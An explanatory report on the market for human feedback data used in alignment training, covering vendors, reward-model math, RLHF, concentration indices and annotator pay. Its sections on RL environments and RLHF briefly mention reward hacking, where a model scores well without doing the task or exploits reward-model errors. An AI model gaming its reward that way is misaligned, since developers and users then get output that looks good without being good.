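# Concentration in the Supply of Human Feedback Data and Its Effects on Alignment Training

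## How human feedback is bought and used in training

Human feedback data consists of judgments, example answers and grading criteria that people write and developers use to train or test AI models. A large language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers then train the model further, in a phase called post-training, to follow instructions and behave as its users and makers intend. The part of post-training that concerns intended behavior is called alignment training, and much of it relies on people's judgments of what a good answer is.

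Labs, the companies that develop general-purpose models, buy much of this work from data vendors, which recruit and manage annotators and sell the data they produce. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as labor middlemen that supply coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists to customers such as OpenAI and Meta. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Labs disclose little about these purchases, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in a system card that it obtains preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing through outside platforms (the clause is reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*).

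The supply of human feedback is concentrated when a few vendors meet most of the demand. One company may then recruit, instruct and check the people whose judgments are used to train several competing models. Any effect on the models depends on how the feedback is collected and used in training.

### One job, from order to delivery

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest edition November 2026) describes the purchase from the buyer's side. Finding a vendor depends partly on connections. Vendors can organize only so many annotators at once, so they favor customers with large budgets or influential names, and newcomers may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches.

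The buyer and vendor then agree on instructions, which are long documents that set priorities and cover corner cases. The lab supplies the prompts and, for comparison tasks, the answers to be compared. These answers should come from a recent version of the model being trained, because each model has its own patterns and judgments of another model's output are less useful. A lab therefore cannot stockpile comparisons far in advance. It is also hard to postpone collection, because vendors book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

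Vendors recruit the contractors. Mercor uses an AI system to interview applicants, and staff then review the interviews (Fortune, 2026). Contractors work under heavy non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

An annotator using the pseudonym Katya described working for Mercor in a story that ran in The Verge and New York Magazine, according to beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, and later in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). After an AI interview, Mercor offered her a job that required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. The company added her to a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and a detailed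 list of what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training or for what purpose. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. On her next assignment, she graded chatbot conversations on how well the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was right.

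Vendors deliver the finished data to the lab in batches, which arrive weekly for six weeks in Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000. The lab uses the early batches largely for calibration and expects to throw out more of them than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Deliveries often go less smoothly. Lambert describes vendors that delivered what they had promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action, and thinks labs probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model. This is a practitioner's account of buying comparisons, and jobs that need scarce experts may run differently.

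### What annotators produce

Katya's assignments yielded different kinds of data, and training uses each kind in its own way.

Example answers are the simplest kind of feedback data. An annotator writes the reply the model should have given, and the lab trains the model to make such replies more probable. Sets of about 10,000 human-written examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to Lambert, large sets of model-written examples now work best on most tasks, so labs have cut back on human writing most for this kind of data.

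In a pairwise comparison, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Labs usually reduce the scale to a plain choice before training. Comparisons are attractive because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. However, the chosen answer may be wrong, since the annotator only judges whether it is better than the other.

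A rubric is a written list of criteria that a grader, usually another AI model, uses to mark an answer. Advisor Perspectives likens writing rubrics to designing a bar exam. Lambert reprints a rubric for a prompt that requests five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its hard rules require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, while softer principles cover clarity and engaging language. Other rubrics give each criterion a numerical weight. The grader applies the same rubric to every attempt at the prompt, so one annotator's oversight recurs each time an attempt is graded.

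Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by having it attempt tasks and scoring the results. An RL environment is the simulated setting in which the model acts. Barber and Denain, who consulted 18 people at labs and startups for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel in which the model must build a pivot table and a program, called a grader, compares the result with a reference solution. People still write the tasks and the graders. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000. Buyers and builders worry most about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task.

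Demand in 2026 is growing fastest for rubrics and environments. 凤凰网 explains that chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever but not reliable enough for real work. Software was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs, and labs have since paid billions of dollars for professionals to write comparably strict tests for other occupations. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, attribute recent major gains in capability to larger amounts of reinforcement learning, which needs tasks that can be scored. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which sells rubrics, argues in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that labs need rubrics more than raw text,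 and the labs' spending is consistent with his claim.

The data still contains human opinion despite the change in product. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, the investor Zhan dismisses the startups' environments as "human feedback in a simulator". The older kinds of work also continue. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) reprints an email from late November 2026 in which Mercor was still recruiting generalists to write prompts and reference answers and to grade model output. Comparisons remain the standard material for style, tone and other qualities that no program can check, and their path from annotator to model is the easiest to write down.

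### From comparisons to a reward model

A lab cannot ask a person about every answer that a model writes during training. It trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer annotators would prefer. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

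P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so annotators are expected to choose A in about 73 cases out of 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73.

To train the reward model, the lab starts with the annotators' choices and looks for the scores that make them most probable under the formula. The loss, or penalty, for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss across all comparisons.

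This standard form treats all the annotators as a single judge whose choices contain some random noise. It handles this noise fairly well. If a fifth of the choices in the example were coin flips, about 68 in 100 would favor A instead of 73, and the fitted gap would shrink from 1 to about 0.77, but A would stay ahead. A leaning that annotators share can reverse the ranking. If a vendor's training had taught all of them to favor longer answers, and B were the longer one, the fit could put B ahead, and no one could tell from the comparisons alone whether B was better or just longer. A vendor effect is the part of a judgment that comes from the vendor and that all its annotators share.

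Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's score as the goal of training. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The cycle repeats over many thousands of prompts with no person in the loop. In its usual form, training maximizes the average of

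r(x, y) − β log(π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and π is the probability of that answer under the new model and under the starting model. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the lab sets its size through β. An answer that has become 7.4 times as probable has its reward lowered by about 2β, since the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. Labs include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained hard enough to score well will exploit the reward model's errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) argues that the problem goes deeper, because the reward model learns what evaluators approve of, which can differ from what is good.

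### InstructGPT and what came after

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-documented early case of this pipeline. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor. They used a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful output. They then trained the annotators, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room.

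OpenAI used this work in three stages of training. Annotators first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its existing model, GPT-3, on those answers. For another 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these comparisons. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. After this training, annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

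Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers. Casper and colleagues note that about half of the annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. To test whether the results depended on the individuals, the researchers divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the omitted group with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for annotators whose data were used in training. A separate set of annotators who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT, at about the same rate. These results are good evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of a few people, but they don't measure vendor effects, because the new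 annotators came from the same vendors as the old ones.

Training recipes have since become larger and more complex. Tülu 3, an openly documented 2024 recipe that Lambert takes as a later landmark, used about a million mostly model-written examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Several 2026 models combine specialist models that developers first train separately. Kimi K3 draws on nine and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten. Each specialty needs its own tasks and graders, which probably helps explain why vendors now advertise physicians and bankers, whereas OpenAI once hired 40 generalists. Models also make many of the judgments that people used to make. Documentation has become less complete. OpenAI published its instructions to InstructGPT's annotators, but Lambert observes that in 2026 no open model comes with fully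 open human preference data and the methods behind it.

### How concentration could reach a model

Data vendors sell in what economists call an upstream market, which supplies an input, and labs compete in a downstream market, selling products made with that input. A change upstream, such as one lab buying a vendor, can therefore affect both the quality of models and the competition between labs.

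Concentration among vendors affects feedback most directly through annotators' working conditions. If annotators have few other vendors to work for, one company's pay, deadlines and checks largely determine how carefully they make each judgment. The vendor's choice of annotators also determines whose preferences the reward model will fit. If several labs use the same annotators, or annotators with the same training, their models may share errors. Casper and colleagues observe that mistakes can correlate across annotators, for instance when task instructions lead many of them to favor evasive answers.

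Labs' business relationships with vendors create other risks. A vendor handles its customers' prompts, instructions and rubrics, which together show fairly well what each lab is trying to improve, and that information could leak to a rival. Barber and Denain list confidentiality among the reasons why labs build environments in-house. Vendors' contractors can also misuse their access to models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data vendors exploited a flaw and used Anthropic's models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. A lab could also lose access to a vendor if a competitor buys it or signs it to exclusive contracts, and the lab could not rely on its old comparisons for long because they go out of date. Finally, a vendor may have a conflict of interest if it tests models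 that it helped to train or if its customers own shares in it.

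## How few vendors supply the leading labs, and why

At least seven data vendors have reached annual sales of $300 million or more, according to company statements, press reports and analysts' estimates. They are Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake, micro1, Snorkel AI and Turing. The same few labs buy from several of them. All seven are private and don't publish full accounts, so outsiders can only estimate their size.

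### The vendors in late 2026

Mercor, which began in 2023 as a hiring tool, has the best-documented finances because journalists obtained papers it had prepared for investors. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about $361 million. Developers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, provided about 91 percent of the half-year total. Mercor has told potential investors that its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

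In November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says the money will go toward research, evaluations and simulated environments, and toward selling to ordinary companies as well as labs. Part of the money went to employees who sold their shares. Riley (2026) points out in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that Mercor has not disclosed how much was new capital.

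Surge AI, which Edwin Chen founded in 2020, grew for years without outside investors. Chen told Forbes that the company had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024 and had been profitable almost from the first day, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* by 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 (2026), published on the Chinese site 虎嗅网. Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' revenue, gives the same figure in *Surge AI* and attributes the growth mainly to about a dozen labs, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts revenue for 2025 at $1.4 billion but gives no source.

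Scale AI is older and was long the best-known vendor. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) gives its 2024 revenue as $870 million, while Sacra's *Scale AI* gives $950 million. Both figures are a poor guide to Scale's present size because they predate June 2025, when Meta bought a 49 percent stake, after which OpenAI stopped buying from Scale.

Handshake started in recruiting and runs a job platform for students. Its chief executive, Garrett Lord, said in August 2026 that its AI business had gone from nothing to about $1 billion in revenue in little more than a year. The recruiting business took over a decade to build and brings in just over $200 million, according to 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026). Micro1 has grown almost as fast. Sacra's *micro1* estimates the company's annualized revenue at $125 million at the end of 2025, $500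 million in August 2026 and $1 billion in October. Snorkel AI, a software company that Stanford researchers founded in 2019, now sells finished datasets and RL environments. *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026) reports that Snorkel's annualized revenue rose from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year. Annualized revenue was $375 million in the week of its latest funding round.

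Turing started by placing remote programmers. Its revenue reached $300 million in 2024, according to The Star's *AI data startup Turing triples revenue to $300 million* (2025). Sacra's *Turing* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta as customers. Invisible competes for similar work, and Sacra's *Micro1 Shifts to Enterprise Copilot Services* describes Invisible and Surge as expanding from labs into healthcare, finance and defense.

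The vendors also advertise the size of their annotator pools, but pool size is a poor measure of how much feedback a vendor delivers. Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, Turing has more than four million, and Surge has contracted with over a million people. Handshake can draw on a professional network of 30 million users, and Snorkel on tens of thousands of specialists. These figures measure different things. Most of Handshake's users joined to find jobs, and Mercor pays 30,000 contractors, well under 1 percent of its network. Snorkel sells more with its tens of thousands of specialists than Turing did in 2024 with four million people. A large pool does make it easier to find a rare specialist.

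### The concentration index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares of all sellers:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is one seller's share in percent. A market with a single seller scores 100² = 10,000, and one with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. Squaring gives large sellers extra weight. A vendor with 40 percent of the market adds 1,600 points, while four vendors with 10 percent each would together add only 400. US antitrust agencies generally treat a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

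The following result is based on the latest figure for each of the seven vendors, under the false assumption that the figures are all from the same year and that there are no other vendors.

| Vendor | Annual sales | Period | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2.0 billion | June 2026, annualized | 28.8 | 829 |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 | 20.2 | 408 |
| Handshake | $1.0 billion | 2026 | 14.4 | 207 |
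| micro1 | $1.0 billion | October 2026, annualized | 14.4 | 207 |
| Scale AI | $0.87 billion | 2024 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Snorkel AI | $0.375 billion | September 2026, annualized | 5.4 | 29 |
| Turing | $0.3 billion | 2024 | 4.3 | 18 |
| Total | $6.945 billion | | 100.0 | 1,854 |

An index of about 1,850 would make this market highly concentrated, but only just, and small changes in the assumptions change the index substantially. Without Scale and Turing, whose figures are two years old, it rises to about 2,430. If the market also contains thirty small vendors with sales of $100 million each, it falls to about 935. The available data are therefore consistent with a market anywhere from unconcentrated to highly concentrated.

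### Why the figures are unreliable

Some of the trouble in ranking vendors comes from annualized revenue, which is usually one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Foody said in July 2026 that Mercor's annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June, so the company must have billed roughly $167 million that month. Its average over the first half of the year was only about $102 million a month. Both numbers can be right, because sales were rising quickly. But doubling the half-year revenue gives about $1.2 billion, which would put Mercor behind Surge.

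Another difficulty is that vendors pass most of what customers pay them (gross revenue) on to annotators and keep the rest (net revenue). Mercor's contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of its billings, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*, which leaves Mercor $600 million to $800 million of its $2 billion. Handshake similarly keeps about $300 million of its $1 billion. Using net figures for these two vendors and reported figures for the other five would leave the index close to 1,850, but Surge would rank first and Mercor would drop to fourth.

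Numbers also change as outlets repeat them. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) presents Mercor's 70 percent as growth over the same period a year earlier, but The Information had compared half a year with the whole previous year. The two estimates of Scale's 2024 revenue differ by $80 million, and neither comes with accounts that could show which is right.

The hardest problem is deciding what belongs in the market. A narrow definition would cover only judgments, example answers and rubrics written to order. A wider one would add RL environments, which Snorkel and Mercor both sell. A still wider one would include the records of ordinary businesses. Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on such records in twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*). It wants internal documents, customer databases and project histories,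 and also human feedback on AI outputs, so a single contract can include both data that fits the narrow definition and data that doesn't. OOAK, a Paris startup, licenses emails, chats and project files from about 70 organizations and uses them to build environments. It sells to leading US labs, but much of its raw material is a by-product of work that people did for other reasons.

Measuring concentration also requires deciding which buyers to count. Labs produce some of this data with their own staff, so it never appears in sales figures. Vendors increasingly serve banks and software companies, and those sales have little to do with how concentrated the supply to labs is. 張 reports that SemiAnalysis estimates each leading lab spends about $1 billion a year on human training data. At that rate, seven labs would account for the $6.9 billion in the table. Seven is plausible, but the match proves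 little, since nobody knows whether SemiAnalysis counted the same products.

### Market shares and dependence

Even an accurate index would not measure how much individual labs and vendors depend on each other. Suppose four labs spend equal amounts with four vendors of equal size. The index is 2,500 however the labs divide their orders. If each lab buys everything from a different vendor, a lab that loses its vendor loses its whole supply, and a vendor that loses its customer loses all its income. If each lab instead splits its orders evenly among the four vendors, a lab that loses one vendor loses a quarter of its supply, and a vendor that loses one customer loses a quarter of its income.

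Three quantities therefore need separate evidence: the vendors' market shares, the share of a lab's feedback that comes from one vendor, and the share of a vendor's revenue that comes from a few labs.

The last of these has the best evidence. Mercor depends heavily on labs as a group, which provide 91 percent of its revenue, but that figure doesn't separate out its largest customer. The Information points to the risk that a large customer such as OpenAI or Anthropic could switch to a rival. Mercor expects the labs' share to fall below a third by 2030, and hopes to be selling much more to startups and large corporations by then. This forecast comes from material meant to attract investors, and the first-half revenue does not yet show such a shift. Surge's reliance on about a dozen labs looks similar, although Sacra's figure is an estimate.

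In March 2026 attackers exposed up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, and Meta, then a big customer, suspended all work with the company indefinitely. Mercor's annualized revenue nevertheless doubled in the four months to July, and Foody says that OpenAI and Anthropic stayed. Mercor could evidently absorb the loss of one large lab while demand from the others was growing. The Next Web suggests that the other labs stayed either out of loyalty or because they had nowhere else to get data on that scale, and the episode is consistent with both explanations.

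Labs do not publish how they divide their orders, so how much a lab depends on any one vendor is largely unknown. Customer lists show that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each buy from Mercor, Surge and Turing. But a lab with five vendors may still buy nearly all its medical rubrics from one, and replacing that vendor would mean repeating the early weeks of calibration.

### What favors a few large vendors

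Recruitment gives large vendors an advantage because labs often ask for unusual specialists at short notice. A vendor with millions of registered people can search its own records, while a newcomer has to advertise, interview and check credentials first. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, told 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 that building expert networks has become difficult. Writing good Python is no longer enough for an engineer, because Mercor also needs to see how that person connects tools inside a customer management system. According to their article, Mercor's staff sometimes live at a customer's site to meet sudden requests.

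Vendors also pay for systems that cost nearly as much for a small order as for a large one. According to Sacra, micro1 bundles its annotators' work with AI interviews for vetting, a secure annotation interface, dashboards that track quality, and payroll and legal compliance in more than 90 countries. Labs that hand over confidential prompts need some assurance of security, and a vendor that has already passed a lab's checks can start that lab's next project sooner. The Mercor breach suggests that size does not guarantee security, but it also gives labs a reason to examine small, unknown suppliers more strictly.

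Mahapatra told 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 that a lab and a vendor design some datasets together for that lab's sole use, while the vendor may deliver others to several customers. The vendor can spread the fixed cost of experts, software and review for a shared dataset across several orders, so a vendor with many customers can charge each of them less or keep a larger profit.

Vendors that have worked with labs know things that outsiders don't. Labs tell suppliers as little as they can, to keep their plans from rivals. "They share what we need to know," OOAK's chief executive, Pierre-Louis Vouteau, said in an interview for *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026). OOAK trains small models to find out which records are worth offering. A vendor that has completed hundreds of projects has seen many more requests and knows which deliveries the labs accepted. Turing has supplied OpenAI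 with coding data since 2022. Jai Das, whose firm Sapphire Ventures invested in Mercor, told Riley that Mercor's years with the labs had produced "something hard to replicate". Das has a financial interest in that claim, and the evidence on new vendors partly contradicts it.

The leading vendors also benefit from having more money. Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating business software for AI agents to practice on, so it didn't have to build such a product itself. Micro1's plan to buy company records relies on financing from Citi and Hercules Capital that a young startup would struggle to obtain.

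### What works against concentration

New vendors have entered the market very quickly. OOAK had three people in June 2026 and about 30 by December, when its annualized revenue had passed $100 million. Its first sizable funding round, at the end of September, raised only $3.7 million. Handshake and micro1 both reached annualized revenue of about $1 billion within two years of being minor suppliers. Chinese startups are attracting investors despite having very few sales. Osawa's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes one with just $30 million in orders, and 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 report that UniPat, less than a year old, was discussing a valuation of $2.5 billion.

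Entry was easier for companies that already had a relevant network or software. Handshake had a network of students and graduates, Turing had a list of programmers, and Snorkel had spent several years developing software for turning expert knowledge into training data. OOAK had no such network and started with business records, which require fewer annotators. These cases show that the established vendors cannot keep others out, but money alone may not be enough to assemble a pool of physicians and tax lawyers in six months.

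The work also limits the advantages of size, because a vendor can rarely sell the same material twice to one lab. In an example from 黄小艺 and 王兆洋, a lab buys 100,000 items and may turn them into 300,000 variations itself, so the vendor has to move to a new area, such as another branch of law. Each new area needs new experts, and their pay rises with the vendor's revenue. Mercor's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Software companies typically keep far more, because producing another copy costs them almost nothing. Mercor forecasts a margin of 56 percent by 2030. That increase could come from selling more software and less labor, or from a stronger bargaining position with customers and annotators.

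Annotators can weaken a vendor's hold on the market by working for its competitors. They are contractors, and a lawyer who registers with Mercor can usually register with Handshake too. The pools that vendors advertise therefore probably overlap, and a rival that offers better-paid projects may be able to recruit the same people instead of building a new network. The vendors do not publish how many annotators they share, so the strength of this effect is unknown.

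Labs can make vendors compete with one another. 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 report that labs have begun to calculate the return on each dataset they buy by training models with and without it and comparing the results. Some have blacklisted vendors that supplied very poor data. Such comparisons make a vendor's reputation less valuable, because a lab can judge an unknown company by a sample of its data.

Growing demand leaves room for every vendor. Mercor estimates that leading labs have obtained only 2 to 5 percent of the data they will need, though it has a commercial interest in that estimate because it sells the data. Demand could also shrink. Shao notes that labs will need fewer examples of each task if models get better at applying what they learn from one task to related work. Small vendors with one product would probably suffer first, and the market could become more concentrated as it contracted.

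### Whether a lead lasts

The leading position does not appear secure, since the largest vendor has probably changed twice in about three years. Scale was the leading vendor in 2023, with annualized revenue of $760 million, but Surge sold more than Scale in 2024. Mercor had gross revenue of only about $10 million that year. Its annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million by September, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, and then to $2 billion in June 2026. Mercor's monthly billings in mid-2026 were well above the monthly average implied by the last known figure for Surge.

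Some customers left Scale because of Meta's stake in it, not because a rival was better, so competition explains only part of its decline. SiliconANGLE suggests that Mercor may have gained some of its business from these customers. But Surge had passed Scale before they left and, according to TBPN Digest, charged two to five times as much, so it apparently won customers on quality. Surge had 110 employees and Scale had more than a thousand, which suggests that a large permanent staff does little to protect a vendor from competitors.

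Mercor now faces the same pressure it once put on others. Micro1's estimated revenue grew eightfold in the ten months to October 2026, reaching half of what Mercor's was in June. Mercor's revenue doubled in four months during the first half of 2026, but the company has told investors to expect growth of 40 percent in the second half, to an annualized $2.8 billion at the end of the year. Slower growth is normal for a larger company, but it gives rivals a chance to catch up.

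On this evidence, a lead in the market lasts a year or two. The top companies have changed, but at each point since 2023 a handful of vendors has supplied much of what the leading labs bought from outside. A change of leader need not reduce concentration, because a newcomer that replaces the leader leaves the number of large vendors unchanged. In a fast-growing market, the newcomer also need not take any business from the others. Surge's sales seem to have risen during 2025 even as Mercor gained on it.

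### Common pools behind different names

Counting companies can make the supply look more varied than it is. Surge recruits through subsidiaries called Data Annotation, Task Up and Get Hybrid, according to the encyclopedia entry *Surge AI*. Bianet's list of labor middlemen includes both Surge and DataAnnotation, as if they were separate suppliers. An annotator who knows only one subsidiary's name may be working for the same company, under the same quality rules, as someone who signed up through another.

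Subcontracting could have a similar effect. A vendor that wins an order too large for its own pool might hire a second vendor to fill part of it. A lab that had bought from both companies to get independent judgments would then receive some judgments from the same people, and might not learn this from either contract. How often this happens is unknown, because vendors keep such arrangements confidential. Resold datasets make the problem worse. When a vendor delivers the same rubrics to several labs, those labs train their models on identical judgments, regardless of market shares.

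## How pay and bargaining power affect the quality of feedback

A data vendor buys work from annotators and sells to labs, so a vendor with few rivals may gain power over both. Its power over annotators is called monopsony power, which is a buyer's ability to pay less than a competitive price. This could make feedback worse if low pay made annotators careless or drove the best of them away. Economists have measured monopsony power in online work, and computer scientists have tested how pay affects quality, but both have mostly studied small tasks that almost anyone can do. There is less evidence on the experts who now write rubrics, and it comes mainly from journalists.

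### How far a buyer can hold down pay

The usual measure of monopsony power is the elasticity of labor supply, e, which is how strongly the amount of work offered to a buyer responds to that buyer's pay. If e is 2, a buyer that cuts pay by 10 percent loses about 20 percent of its workers. In a perfectly competitive market e is infinite, because everyone would leave after the smallest cut. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) treats values below about 10 as a sign of meaningful power.

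The elasticity determines the most profitable wage. Suppose an hour of annotation is worth v to a vendor, which pays every annotator the same wage, w, and attracts hours in proportion to w^e. Its profit is then proportional to (v − w) × w^e, which reaches its maximum at

w = v × e / (1 + e)

If e is 2, a vendor that earns $60 from an hour of work would pay the annotator $40. Paying $45 would attract 27 percent more hours, but the vendor would keep $15 per hour instead of $20, so its total profit would fall by 5 percent. Annotators would get half the value of their work if e were 1 and 80 percent if it were 4. Most of the estimates that Caldwell and colleagues review, from many industries and countries, are between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2.

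The formula does not include the number of employers. Employers gain monopsony power when there are few of them, but also when workers have trouble finding other jobs or differ in which jobs they like. Even a very large employer has little power over workers who regard other jobs as equally good. A concentration index therefore can't show by itself whether vendors underpay annotators.

### Measurements from Mechanical Turk

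The closest measurements to annotation come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where requesters post small tasks at a fixed price and workers choose among them. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) examines how long about 645,000 batches of tasks stayed on the site between 2014 and 2017. If workers cared a lot about pay, well-paid batches should have disappeared much sooner. Because requesters may pay more for tasks that people dislike, the researchers trained machine-learning models to predict each batch's pay and duration from its title, description and other features, then compared the parts that the models could not predict. A batch that paid 10 percent more than predicted disappeared only about 0.8 percent sooner, which implies an elasticity of 0.08.

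Dube and colleagues also reanalyzed five experiments that set pay at random. One offered three equal groups, totaling 1,800 workers, 3, 4 or 5 cents to classify a product review as positive or negative. Of these workers, 357 took the job at 3 cents, 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents. Raising pay by two-thirds thus attracted 4 percent more workers, an elasticity of about 0.07. The average elasticity across the five experiments, with more weight on the precise ones, was 0.14. In the final version, published in 2020, Dube and colleagues summarized all their estimates as around 0.1.

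At e = 0.1, the formula gives 0.1/1.1, so a profit-maximizing requester would pay workers about 9 percent of what their work was worth to it. Dube and colleagues used a fuller model that combines the elasticities for attracting and keeping workers, and concluded that workers received less than 20 percent of that value. Both percentages assume that requesters use all their bargaining power. Some do not. For example, research funders such as Russell Sage have set minimum wages for crowdwork.

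Mechanical Turk had many requesters, but Kingsley, Gray and Suri found in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets* that 10 percent of requesters posted over 98 percent of the tasks. Dube and colleagues attribute the low elasticity of labor supply mainly to workers' differing tastes and to poor information. Workers could not sort tasks by real hourly pay, and requesters varied in how reliably they approved finished work. A market with many data vendors could therefore still pay annotators badly if projects were hard to compare.

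### Why experts may have more bargaining power

Expert annotators have stronger reasons to look for a better offer, since a lawyer choosing several weeks of work could gain thousands of dollars, while searching makes little sense when the gain is two cents. Bianet reports rates of $150 an hour or more, and Ngo (2025), in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, gives Mercor's average as $90. Some experts annotate alongside a full-time job, so they can afford to turn down a project. They can also register with several vendors.

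Caldwell and colleagues describe an experiment that gave Uber drivers the chance to earn 10 to 50 percent more per trip for a week. Drivers who could also work for Lyft responded more strongly to Uber's pay. The central estimate of the elasticity was still only about 2, far below what a competitive market would produce. If annotators behave similarly, a rival vendor with open projects protects their pay, and a merger of vendors would weaken that protection.

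A shortage of other work also weakens the experts' bargaining position. The Verge feature excerpted by beSpacific describes vendors recruiting highly educated people who cannot find enough work. Handshake found that job postings on its platform had fallen by more than 16 percent in a year, while listings received 26 percent more applications. Handshake also sells annotation, and it recruits annotators from these job seekers.

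Annotators can also lose time when they change vendors. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Scale AI's Outlier platform and its competitors. It reports that Outlier's contractors are mostly unpaid for training and meetings. Someone who has completed unpaid training has less reason to leave for a slightly better rate, because the next vendor may require more of it.

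No published study gives an elasticity for expert annotators. Mercor's contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of what it bills, which allows a rough estimate. If the formula held exactly and an hour's work were worth the billed amount to Mercor, the elasticity would be between 1.5 and 2.3, about the same as for a typical employer. But Mercor also has to pay for recruiting, software and review, so the work is worth less to it than the billed amount and the elasticity would be higher. Caldwell and colleagues also warn against such inferences, because employers have other reasons to pay well. Experts probably have much more bargaining power than workers on Mechanical Turk, but the size of the difference is unknown.

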